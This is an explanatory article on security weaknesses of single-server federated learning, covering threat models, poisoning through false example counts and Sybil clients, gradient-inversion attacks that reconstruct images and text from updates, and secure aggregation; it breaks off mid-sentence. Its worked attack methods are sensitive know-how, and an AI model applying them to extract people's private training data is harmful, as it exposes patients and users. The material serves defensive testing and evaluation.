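# Security weaknesses of single-server federated learning: leaked updates, Sybil identities, denial of service and dishonest participants

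## How a single-server federation works and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners hold separately. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result, but not the data, to a central server, which averages the results into an improved shared model. The term comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues applied the method to phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The most useful data on phones, such as typed messages and photographs, is also private. Researchers have since proposed the method for hospitals, insurers and drug companies.

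The participants are called clients and the central machine is called the server. The server never receives raw data, but it receives numbers that the clients compute from that data, and it has to trust those numbers. The clients rely on the server to send them a genuine model and to keep running. Most of the method's security problems come from this mutual dependence.

### One training round

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. The word-prediction model in the 2016 experiments had 4,950,544 of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's error on examples with known answers. Each step computes the gradient, a list of the same length that gives, for each parameter, how fast the error would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The step then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the process repeats with a new gradient.

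A federation does this work in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the eligible clients. A phone might be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current shared model, called the global model, and a program for training it.
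3. Each client trains the model on its own data.
4. The clients upload their updates and the server combines them. It may drop slow clients once enough others have answered.
5. The server changes the global model accordingly, and the next round begins.

An update is either a gradient or the change in the parameters after local training. The usual rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If $S_t$ is the set of clients that the server selected in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ declares, and $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model that client $k$ has after local training, then the new global model is

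$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k.$$

A client with twice as many examples therefore has twice the influence. Because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, the server gets the same result if it averages the clients' changes and adds that average to the old model.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and three clients, with 100 examples each, send updates of 1, 2 and 3. The average, weighted by the number of examples each client declares, is 2. If the third client declares 1,800 examples while still holding 100, the weighted sum becomes 100 × 1 + 100 × 2 + 1,800 × 3 = 5,700, the declared total becomes 2,000, and the average rises to 2.85. The false count raises the third client's weight from one third to nine tenths, and the formula includes no check on the counts that clients declare.

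Clients usually take many training steps before they upload anything, because communication is the main bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues tested this on next-word prediction, using posts by more than 500,000 authors and 200 clients per round. Reaching 10.5% accuracy took 820 rounds when each client sent one plain gradient, but 35 with FedAvg, where clients train for many steps first. The averaging works because all clients start the round from the same parameters. When the researchers averaged two digit-recognition models, the result was better than both if the models had started from the same random parameters, but worse than either if they had not. Each client therefore has to accept a starting model from the server in every round, which a dishonest server can exploit.

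Data also differs between clients. Statisticians call such data non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed". For example, two people write the same letter with a different slant, kangaroos appear in photographs from Australia and rarely elsewhere, the word likely to follow a phrase varies by region, and some clients have far more data than others. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect on training by sorting a set of handwritten digits so that most of 100 clients held only two of the ten digits. Reaching 99% accuracy then took 229 rounds, against 20 with shuffled data and the same settings. But on Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, the uneven data needed fewer rounds than a balanced, shuffled version (41 against 192), perhaps because a few roles have very many lines.

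Harmful updates can be hard to spot because an honest update may also be quite unlike the average, as when a client holds only ones and sevens. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, find that skewed data makes it easier for attackers to pass off harmful updates and to infer whether a particular record was in a client's training set.

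### Phones and institutions

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device federations, which consist of phones or other small devices, from cross-silo federations of organisations. A cross-device federation typically draws on a million to ten billion devices and selects 50 to 5,000 of them per round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part only once, and the server has no lasting identifier for it. At least 5% of the selected phones will probably drop out of a round. A cross-silo federation has perhaps 2 to 100 clients. The server can identify each one, and they are almost always available.

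Google's Gboard keyboard is a cross-device system. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) report that all of its production language models trained on user data now combine federated learning with differential privacy. This guarantee limits how much one person's data can change the result, and is obtained by clipping updates and adding noise. They describe the system as one "with a trusted server". Differential privacy therefore limits what the finished model can reveal about a user, but users still rely on Google to handle their updates before they are averaged.

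Four American cancer centres (Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins) have formed the Cancer AI Alliance. Boutros (2026) gives a strong reason for hospitals to federate in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*: the total number of patients may be large, but their records lie in many separate health systems that cannot easily pool them. Fred Hutch (2026) describes eight pilot projects on the alliance's platform, including one to predict which patients with cancer that has spread to the bones would benefit most from early radiation. Each participating centre trains the model behind its own firewall on about 70% of its de-identified records and keeps the rest for testing. It sends the model weights to a central location, which merges them with those from the other centres and returns an updated model.

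Federations of institutions and federations of phones face different threats. If four centres hold similar amounts of data, each controls about a quarter of the average, so a single bad participant can do a lot of damage, though the others know who it is and can hold it to a contract. One phone among 5,000 controls a five-thousandth of the average, so the greater threat is someone who enrols thousands of devices, or pretends to. Institutions may also be business competitors, which gives some of them a motive to take the global model and contribute little to it.

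### Attackers and their aims

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals match the three properties that computer security has long tried to protect. An attack on confidentiality extracts information about the training data. An attack on integrity makes the model give wrong outputs, either in general or, with a backdoor, only on inputs the attacker has chosen. An attack on availability keeps people from getting a working model when they need it.

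| Attacker | Sees | Controls | Can attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Traffic between clients and server, and its contents if nobody encrypts them | Nothing | Confidentiality |
| Honest-but-curious server | Every message from clients, in every round | Nothing beyond its assigned task | Confidentiality |
| Malicious server | The same messages | Who takes part, which model each client receives, which updates count | All three |
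| Curious client | Its own data, and the global model in rounds it joins | Nothing beyond its assigned task | Confidentiality |
| Poisoning client | The same as a curious client | Its data, local training, update and declared number of examples | Integrity, and availability if training never converges |
| Owner of many Sybils (fake identities) | The global model whenever the server selects one of them | Many updates at once | All three |
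| Outsider who floods the server | Nothing inside the federation | The volume of traffic reaching the server | Availability |

"Server" here means whoever has full control of the machine, whether its rightful operator or an intruder. The server can therefore be malicious even if the company that runs it is honest.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and studies the updates it receives, while a malicious server can also break the protocol. In the attack described in *No More Guessing* (2026), the server alters the parameters it sends out so that clients' updates reveal more. The attack assumes that clients apply whatever model they receive without checking it. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a design that spreads the server's work over at least two machines, accounts for other attacks, in which a malicious server drops or changes selected updates, sends clients a false global model, or learns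 something from which updates the total includes.

A client sees much less than the server, but in a small federation it may see enough to recover another client's update. With two clients of equal size, the change in the global model is the average of their two updates, so either client can double that change and subtract its own update to get the other's exactly. With thousands of clients, the same subtraction gives only a combination of all the other clients' updates. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) allows for clients that try to infer other clients' data and also poison the model, by sending harmful updates or training on falsified data to damage or steer it.

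The table covers training, but users can also attack the finished model. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, count users among the adversaries because they hold or can query it. The operator of a model that ships on hundreds of millions of phones has to assume that some users will reverse-engineer it.

Designers of protections differ widely in which of these attackers they consider, so any comparison should start there. *MedHE* (2025), a scheme for hospitals, addresses a curious server and a passive eavesdropper, but not poisoning clients or network attackers who alter messages. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes a fully trusted server and addresses curious clients. Although both are privacy protections, only MedHE's threat model covers the main concern of a hospital that distrusts the server's operator.

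Collusion between the server and clients increases the threat, since the server chooses who takes part in each round and could share what it sees with clients it controls. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) excludes such collusion from its main threat model because large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run the servers while the clients may be anonymous individuals, though an appendix drops this assumption. The argument is reasonable for a phone keyboard but weaker for a group of hospitals or banks, where the clients are also regulated organisations and the server may belong to one of them or to a contractor.

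### What local data leaves exposed

Federated learning can help protect privacy because, as McMahan and colleagues note, an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, generally contains much less, and need not be kept by the server after use. But an update could still reveal up to the whole dataset. They give the example of a simple text model that looks only at which words occur. A word that the user never typed cannot affect the error, so its entry in the gradient is zero, and the non-zero entries reveal which words the user did type. Larger models and longer local training make updates harder to interpret but do not remove the risk, and gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training data from an update, works on images too. Avent and colleagues accordingly find no formal guarantee of privacy in the basic method.

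Data protection authorities have reached a similar position. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), a joint report by the Spanish agency AEPD and the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns organisations not to assume that the exchanged data or the resulting models are anonymous. In Britain, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) advises organisations to assess whether an attacker could manipulate the model or observe gradients, a single client's update or the model's changes over time.

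Keeping data local may even weaken integrity, because the server cannot inspect examples it never receives. This is why the server accepted the false count of 1,800 in the earlier calculation. A server could ignore declared counts and weight all clients equally, but the third client could then send 5.55 instead of 3, and the average of 1, 2 and 5.55 is again 2.85. If the server also rejects any value above 3, the attacker can register 18 clients, each declaring a believable 100 examples and sending a believable 3. Together with the two honest clients, they again produce an average of 2.85. This last attack exploits the enrolment process, which no averaging rule controls.

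Availability depends on the server because every round passes through it, and Avent and colleagues identify it as a potential single point of failure. The protocol tolerates the loss of some phones in each round because others can replace them, but the server has no replacement unless the operator has arranged a backup. If it goes down, the clients still have their data and the last global model they downloaded, and each can go on training alone, but they can't learn from each other until it returns.

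## Measuring what one client's update reveals

To reconstruct a client's training data, an attacker needs that client's update and the global model the client computed it from. Whoever controls the server has both, and an eavesdropper can record both from an unencrypted connection. Either attacker can work on copies afterwards without interfering with training, so the client has no way to notice.

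Attackers who see one client's update may recover exact copies of every record or nothing recognisable. How much they recover depends mainly on the type of model, how many examples were used to compute the update and how the client trained.

### Exact recovery from a fully connected layer

In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. Each output unit, or neuron, multiplies the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by weights and adds a constant called the bias:

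$$z = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b.$$

Training computes an error signal $\delta = \partial L/\partial z$, which is how fast the error $L$ rises as $z$ rises. A small increase in $w_i$ raises $z$ by $x_i$ times as much, while a small increase in $b$ raises $z$ by the same amount. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \delta x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial L/\partial w_i}{\partial L/\partial b} = x_i.$$

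Suppose the input is (2, 5), perhaps a patient's numbers of earlier admissions and current medications, and the error signal is 0.1. The client sends weight gradients of 0.2 and 0.5 and a bias gradient of 0.1. The attacker divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets 2 and 5. This calculation doesn't require the weights or the rest of the network, and it fails only if the error signal is zero. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that an attacker can recover the input to any fully connected layer this way, wherever the layer sits in the network.

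Clients usually compute a gradient over a batch of several examples, which mixes them. If the batch also contains a second patient with input (4, 1) and error signal 0.3, the weight gradients become 0.1 × (2, 5) + 0.3 × (4, 1) = (1.4, 0.8) and the bias gradient becomes 0.4. Averaging over the batch would halve all three numbers without changing their ratios. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (3.5, 2), which is a quarter of the first patient's input plus three quarters of the second's. If the second error signal were −0.3, the result would be (5, −1), which is impossible because the number of medications can't be negative.

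*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the ratio is always a mix of the batch's inputs with weights that add up to one, although some weights may be negative. With two patients, every neuron's ratio falls on the straight line through their two records, so the attacker knows the line but not where on it the two records are. Without added noise, the number of independent directions in the weight gradient usually reveals the batch size as well.

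The mixture is easier to undo in the many networks that follow the layer with a ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. An example whose $z$ is negative at a neuron sends no error signal back through it, so that example contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, division recovers that example exactly.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, show how each recovered example can expose others. Once the attacker has found (2, 5) through another neuron, running it through a copy of the model gives its error signal, 0.1. Subtracting that example's share from the mixed gradient leaves (1.2, 0.3) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (4, 1).

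One experiment used a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and random starting weights, and the client sent the gradient of a single batch. An honest-but-curious server recovered on average 94.7% of a batch of 128 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, but only 17.5% of a batch of 256. Handwritten digits were harder to recover, at 48.4% of a batch of 64 and 1.7% of a batch of 128. The attack finds atypical examples first, because they activate neurons that the others do not. In one batch of 256 it recovered 61 images, mostly unusually dark ones. If the same holds for medical records, the patients at greatest risk are those with unusual values, who may also be the easiest to identify.

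The attack requires a network that begins with a fully connected layer and a ReLU. Networks for tabular data often begin this way, but image classifiers rarely do. Most image classifiers have a fully connected layer only at the end, and as *ARES* (2026) points out, division recovers only the direct inputs to that layer. Those inputs are features, the network's internal summary of the picture, which an attacker must still try to turn back into an image.

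The last layer's gradient exposes the label, the answer the model is supposed to learn. For a classifier trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, the error signal for each class is the model's predicted probability for that class, minus one if the class is correct. For a single example, only the correct class therefore has a negative signal. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) used this sign difference in *iDLG* to read labels from shared gradients. If the label is a diagnosis, the attacker learns it without reconstructing the scan.

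### Reconstruction by gradient matching

Most image models begin with convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights all over the picture, so simple division doesn't return the image. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced division with a search. The attacker starts from random noise $x'$ and a random label $y'$, and computes the gradient that a client holding them would have sent. The attacker then adjusts $x'$ and $y'$, leaving the model alone, to bring that gradient closer to the client's real gradient $g$:

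$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \nabla_w L(x', y') - g \right\rVert^2.$$

As the noise's gradients approach the client's, the noise may turn into the client's picture. Zhu and colleagues recovered digits, faces and other small images almost pixel for pixel, and most of the wording of three sentences from a conference website. The conditions favoured the attacker because the networks had random weights, the batches held at most eight images, and the researchers had replaced ReLU with a smoother function to give the search the smooth derivatives it needs.

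Geiping and colleagues made the attack work on more ordinary networks. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, reasoning that a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, and added a penalty that favours smooth images. They reconstructed recognisable ImageNet photographs from a trained 152-layer network, and several images from a batch of 100. Some photographs leaked far more than others. Two pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, came out clearly, while a black swan left almost nothing usable. Trained networks also pulled the results towards typical members of a class, for instance by giving an owl larger eyes. A convincing detail may therefore come from the model rather than the client's photograph.

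The same caution applies to attacks that use an image generator trained on public pictures. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains that the attacker searches over the generator's short input code instead of over every pixel, which rules out most meaningless images from the start. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists other extensions, including attacks on large batches and attacks that accumulate evidence over many rounds. Attacks over many rounds are a greater concern for hospitals than for phones, since a hospital may send an update on the same patients in every round.

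### Recovering text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gradual adjustment suits pixels better than tokens, because there is nothing halfway between two words. But a fixed vocabulary lets the attacker test every entry in turn, as the attack in *DAGER* (2024) does.

The model represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers, called its embedding, and $d$ is the model's hidden dimension. It is 768 in the basic version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMa-2. An attention layer, which relates the tokens to each other, multiplies the embeddings by a weight matrix $W$. If $Z$ contains the embeddings of the batch's $b$ tokens, one per row, and $Q = ZW$, then

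$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}.$$

As in the fully connected layer, each column of this gradient is a mix of the inputs. The set of all possible mixes is called the span. If $d$ is 3 and the batch has two tokens, the span is a plane in three-dimensional space. The embeddings of the two tokens lie on that plane, and any other token's embedding is very unlikely to. The attacker measures how far each vocabulary entry is from the span and keeps those at a distance of practically zero.

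This span check identifies the tokens but not the sentences they form, so the attacker uses the next attention layer to find their order. In models that process text from left to right, the numbers at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker can therefore build a sentence one token at a time, keeping each extension that passes the span check in the second layer. In a GPT-2 batch of 32 sequences with 391 tokens in total, the first check cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second left only the correct 32.

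The method fails when the batch has as many independent tokens as the model has dimensions. In the three-dimensional example, a third token turns the plane into the whole space, and every word in the vocabulary passes. The limit applies to the whole batch, and 64 sequences of the same average length would contain 782 tokens, more than GPT-2's 768 dimensions. On film reviews, the attack's word overlap with the original text was 98.0% for 32 reviews, 2.8% for 64 and zero for 128. With LLaMa-2, which has 4,096 dimensions, the overlap was still 99.7% for 128 reviews. A larger model can thus leak more from the same batch. The attack also applies to the sum of many clients' gradients, which has the same form as the gradient of one large batch.

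Longer local training gave little protection in these experiments. When a client made ten passes over 16 reviews before sending its update, the overlap was still 95.4%, though raising the learning rate fivefold lowered it to 84.2%. The overlap was 94–95% for updates from LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices instead of the full model. The attack was less effective on BERT, where the overlap fell to 37.1% with only eight reviews. BERT reads text in both directions at once, so the attacker cannot build sentences word by word.

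DAGER also depends on distances very close to zero, so slight noise or rounding can make it reject the right tokens. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, June 2026) removed that weakness. Its attack starts with random embeddings and moves them gradually towards the spans of the first 15 layers. It replaces each embedding with the nearest real token only at the end. The table gives the single-token overlap, in percent, for 16-token passages on Google's Gemma-3-4B.

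| Passages in the batch | Noise added to each gradient entry (standard deviation) | DAGER | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 93.7 | 98.8 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0 | 97.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 71.1 |
| 8 | None | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| 8 | 0.00001 | 0.0 | 83.9 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 19.4 |

Storing the gradients in a common 16-bit format also reduced DAGER's recovery to zero, but TIGER still recovered 94.5% of the tokens from four passages. A team that tested such a system with DAGER alone would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. In a separate test, the model's accuracy after fine-tuning barely changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, so the noise levels in the table have little effect on accuracy but also provide little protection. The experiment tested noise alone, not full differential privacy.

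TIGER also works on models that read in both directions. On EmbeddingGemma, it recovered 60.3% of the tokens from a batch of 256, but the smallest noise level reported cut its result for a single passage from 90.8% to 48.1%. The attacker must know the number and length of the sequences, and even then the signal weakens as the token count approaches the hidden dimension.

### Inferring facts without recovering records

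An update can reveal private facts even when an attacker cannot reconstruct the record behind it. An attacker can use membership inference to try to determine whether a particular record was in the client's batch, or property inference to try to determine whether the batch included a record with some characteristic. Zhu and colleagues describe earlier attacks of both kinds, in which the attacker trains a binary classifier on gradients. The characteristic may be unrelated to the model's task. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition update that reveals whether the person is wearing a hat. In a federation of cancer centres, membership alone could disclose that someone is a patient.

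### Why attacks on modern image models often fail

Two Swedish healthcare providers ran a pilot to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the model weights could expose sensitive information through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* as their reason for asking when such attacks work.

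The researchers tested an honest-but-curious server under conditions that favored the attack. In most tests, the client trained on one image for one step, and the attacker knew the label. The researchers tuned the attack automatically, ran it 30 times on each ImageNet model and chose a target image that had proved easy to reconstruct. They tested image classifiers, including Swin, ViT, ConvNeXt, MaxViT and ResNet, and the object detectors YOLOv8, RetinaNet and DETR.

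| Model | Conditions | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | ImageNet, one image | Coarse structure and colours |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, two images | Almost entirely noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet, one image | Weak traces of colour |
| ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T | ImageNet, one image | Almost entirely noise |
| Swin-T, SwinV2-T | First layers adapted to 32 × 32 pixel images | Accurate |
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | Training mode, 16 small images | Recognisable |
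| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | Training mode, 16 small images | Nothing meaningful |
| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | Inference mode | Recognisable |
| YOLOv8-nano | Training mode, one image | Noise |
| YOLOv8-nano | Inference mode, one image | Faint but visible structure |
| RetinaNet, DETR | Either mode, one image | Noise |

In training mode, batch normalisation rescales the network's internal values using the mean and spread of the client's current images, so the gradient depends on the unknown images in a more complicated way. In inference mode, it uses fixed averages from earlier training, which makes the attacker's problem simpler. Clients normally train in training mode, so an attack demonstrated in inference mode may be weak evidence about real systems. Normalisation is only part of the explanation, however, since RetinaNet resisted in both modes.

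A search for a client's image may fail because the gradient lacks the necessary information or because the search didn't find it. Valadi and colleagues devised a test to distinguish these cases that takes less computation. It moves in small steps from random noise to the true image and checks whether each step improves the gradient match more than ten random steps of equal size. For YOLOv8-nano in training mode, a random step improved the match more 97% of the time, so an attacker starting from noise would have no reliable direction to follow. In inference mode, a random step never improved the match more.

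These results are good evidence that plain gradient matching fails on the tested models, because nearly every condition favored the attacker. They don't rule out other attacks. Valadi and colleagues excluded attacks that use image generators or other learned knowledge about the client's pictures, and they note that an earlier attack of this kind did reconstruct full-size images from ViT gradients. They tried only one target per setting and judged success partly by eye. They also warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the designs they found vulnerable.

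Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered most of a batch of 128, and the difference comes from the network's first layer. Valadi and colleagues set aside methods based on exact formulas because these typically require the server to tamper with the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's later attack works without tampering if the network starts with a fully connected layer and a ReLU. Models for tabular data, like the one in the Swedish pilot, may well have that design, and the experiments on images cannot show that such models are safe.

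### Testing one's own system

An operator can run these attacks before any real client joins. The test needs the exact software that clients will run and stand-in records that resemble the real data, such as public scans or invented messages. The tester records the update the software would send, gives it and the global model to someone playing the attacker, and compares the reconstruction with the original records. Valadi and colleagues have published their attack code in a toolkit called LeakPro.

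The attacks to try depend on the architecture: division and the subtraction method for a network that begins with a fully connected layer, both span attacks for a language model, and gradient matching with and without a generator for an image model. Testing a simplified model instead of the real one can overstate or understate leakage. SwinV2-T leaked when adapted to small images but resisted in its standard form. The numerical format also affects the result. Valadi and colleagues' attack on YOLOv8-nano produced a blank image in ordinary precision and visible structure in double precision.

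Tests should cover the smallest batch size that occurs in practice as well as the average. A phone owner who has typed one message produces a batch of one, even if the operator's limit is higher. For text, the total token count is what matters. Eight messages of 30 tokens each contain 240 tokens, well under GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Sixty-four such messages contain 1,920, which exceeds 768 but not LLaMa-2's 4,096.

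Several local steps make image reconstruction harder. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), reconstructions stayed poor even when the server knew the client's training settings and could simulate them precisely. The DAGER results show that text can still be recovered after ten passes over the data. A client with a single record gets no protection from the extra steps if the network begins with a fully connected layer and the client uses plain gradient descent. Every step changes that layer's weights by a multiple of $\delta x_i$ and its bias by the same multiple of $\delta$, so the ratio of the total weight change to the total bias change is still $x_i$.

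The training stage matters because several of the strongest demonstrations used random weights. A real federation has random weights only in its first rounds, or never if it starts from a pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues wrote that their attack could happen at any time during training, but they tested only random weights. DAGER worked about as well on GPT-2 after two passes of fine-tuning as before. It makes sense to record updates from the first round, the middle of training and the end.

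Before testing, the tester should decide what counts as a leak, because similarity scores can mislead. Valadi and colleagues' reconstruction from ConvNeXt-T scored 0.343 on a standard scale of image similarity, close to the 0.387 of Swin-T, yet it showed only vague colour while Swin-T's had recognisable structure. With text, a low score can understate a leak, since a 20% overlap may consist of common words or may include a name and a diagnosis. A better criterion is whether the attacker learns something that would harm or identify a person, including a label, a property of the data, or whether the person's record was in the training data. The tester should also have the attacker's generator or language model guess without the update, since only the improvement over that guess is leakage from training.

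An evaluation should report the result for the worst record, because an average would hide the difference between the tench and the black swan. The sample should include unusual records because the subtraction attack finds those first. The probe can screen designs with relatively little computation, since it takes about 4,000 passes through the model, while one full attack takes roughly 10,000 steps that each require more computation. But it cannot certify them, because on full-size ImageNet pictures it scored every model as vulnerable, including the resistant ones. A failed attack rules out only that attack under those settings, so a new model, a smaller batch or a stronger published method calls for another test.

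## Protecting updates with encryption, secure aggregation and noise

Anyone who can read a single client's update can try to reconstruct the data behind it. Encryption in transit hides updates from eavesdroppers on the network, and secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, which sees only their sum. The global model, which every client receives, also carries traces of the training data, and neither method removes them. Limiting these traces requires adding noise, which reduces the model's accuracy.

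### Encryption in transit

Clients normally connect to the server through TLS, the protocol that also secures websites. They agree on a secret key with the server and check a certificate to confirm that they have reached the right one. An eavesdropper then sees only scrambled data and can't alter it without the receiver noticing. The server decrypts every update, so TLS doesn't protect updates from whoever controls the server.

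An eavesdropper can also store encrypted traffic and try to read it later. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms but said that the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. The risk is greatest for data that stays sensitive for decades. For example, if a hospital's update reveals an inherited disease, that information will still matter to the patient and the patient's children years later. Nobody can re-encrypt traffic that an eavesdropper has already copied, so a hospital has good reason to adopt the post-quantum standards before any attack becomes public.

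### Secure aggregation

FedAvg needs only the sum of the clients' weighted updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol that gives the server this sum and hides the individual updates. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of the two adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds the masked updates together.

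Suppose three clients hold updates of 3, 5 and 10. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 7, clients 1 and 3 share the mask 4, and clients 2 and 3 share the mask 2.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | + 7 + 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | − 7 + 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | − 4 − 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 0 | 18 |

For a weighted average, each client can multiply its update by its number of examples, then mask both the product and the number before sending them. The server divides the sum of the products by the sum of the example counts. Because the server never sees an individual count, a client that declares 1,800 examples while holding 100 becomes even harder to notice.

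With masks this small, a server that knew their range could rule out some updates. The real protocol therefore uses arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. If the numbers wrap at 100 and the mask between clients 1 and 2 is 60, client 1 sends 67, client 2 sends 47 (5 − 60 + 2 is −53, and adding 100 gives 47) and client 3 still sends 4. The total is 118, which wraps to 18. If every mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so is every number that a client sends, whatever its update. Clients must round their updates to whole numbers before adding masks, and the wrapping point must be higher than the largest possible sum of the updates.

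An update may have millions of entries, and each entry needs its own mask. To save bandwidth, two clients agree on one short number, called a seed, and each generates the same long list of masks from it. They use Diffie–Hellman key agreement to agree on the seed through the server without the server learning it. In a toy version, each client raises 5 to a secret power and publishes the remainder after division by 23. A client with the secret 4 publishes 4, because 625 is 27 × 23 + 4, and a client with the secret 3 publishes 10. The first client then raises 10 to the power 4, the second raises 4 to the power 3, and both get a remainder of 18, which becomes their seed. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no published method lets an ordinary computer work out the secrets from what the clients publish.

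Diffie–Hellman key agreement is not one of the post-quantum standards. If someone broke it, a server that had kept the public keys and masked updates from an old round could remove the masks. An operator that upgrades TLS to post-quantum cryptography should therefore upgrade this key agreement too.

Phones often drop out mid-round. If client 3 goes offline after agreeing on its masks, the server holds 14 and 0, and their total exceeds the correct 8 by the uncancelled masks 4 and 2. To prepare for this, each client splits its secret key into shares beforehand and gives one to every other client. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, but $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about it. The remaining clients send the server their shares of client 3's key, and the server uses them to work out the uncancelled masks. If fewer than $t$ clients remain, the server can't recover the sum and the round fails.

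This repair could expose a client that was only slow. If client 3's number, 4, arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, the server can add the masks, 4 and 2, back to it and read the update, 10. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol therefore makes each client add a private mask and share out that mask's seed among the other clients, as it does its key. The others release their shares of the key if the client has dropped out, or of the seed if its number has arrived. An honest client never releases both for the same client, although a server that lies about who dropped out may try to collect both.

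For 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit entries, the protocol required 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unprotected. The overhead can be negligible in a small federation. *SecFD-FL* (2026) describes five clients that train a model of 46,860 parameters to forecast demand for electric-vehicle charging. They exchange keys once, using 640 bytes in total, and each client spends about 10 milliseconds per round generating masks, less than 0.1% of the training time.

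Waiting is a bigger problem for large federations, because the original secure aggregation protocol needs several exchanges per round. *DisAgg* (2026) reviews newer protocols in which each client sends a single message, but which require heavier cryptography. The protocol in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) sends about 12 times as much data as unprotected updates would.

### What the sum still reveals

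Client 3, which sent 10, can work out from the total of 18 that the other two clients sent 8 between them. The server learns less from the total, but Bonawitz and colleagues observe that, in a keyboard model, it can still learn that at least one person in the round typed a given word, though not who. This is harmless for a common word, but less so for an unusual surname typed next to the name of an illness, which identifies someone whichever phone it came from.

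Secure aggregation generally hides each client's data better when more clients take part. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Ezzeldin, 2022) derives an upper bound on how much the sum of the updates reveals about one user's data. For clients that send plain gradients, the bound shrinks as the number of users grows. But it limits only the average leakage, so it guarantees little for a person whose data is unlike everyone else's. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) concludes that secure aggregation needs added noise to guarantee differential privacy for an individual's dataset, because the other clients' updates are not enough to hide it.

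Clients can also see the sum of the updates. Every client receives the global model before and after a round, and with simple averaging the difference between the two is the sum, up to a scaling factor. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, used this to recover other clients' sentences as an ordinary participant. Their attacker follows the protocol, contributes an honest update and recovers the sentences offline. Neither TLS nor secure aggregation prevents this, because the attacker uses only what the federation is supposed to send it.

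The attacker first divides the change in the global model by the learning rate, which gives the average gradient, and then subtracts its own contribution. With several other clients, what remains is a mixture of many sentences, and the attack in DAGER fails on such mixtures once they contain about as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions. Shrikanth and colleagues get past that limit with a loop:

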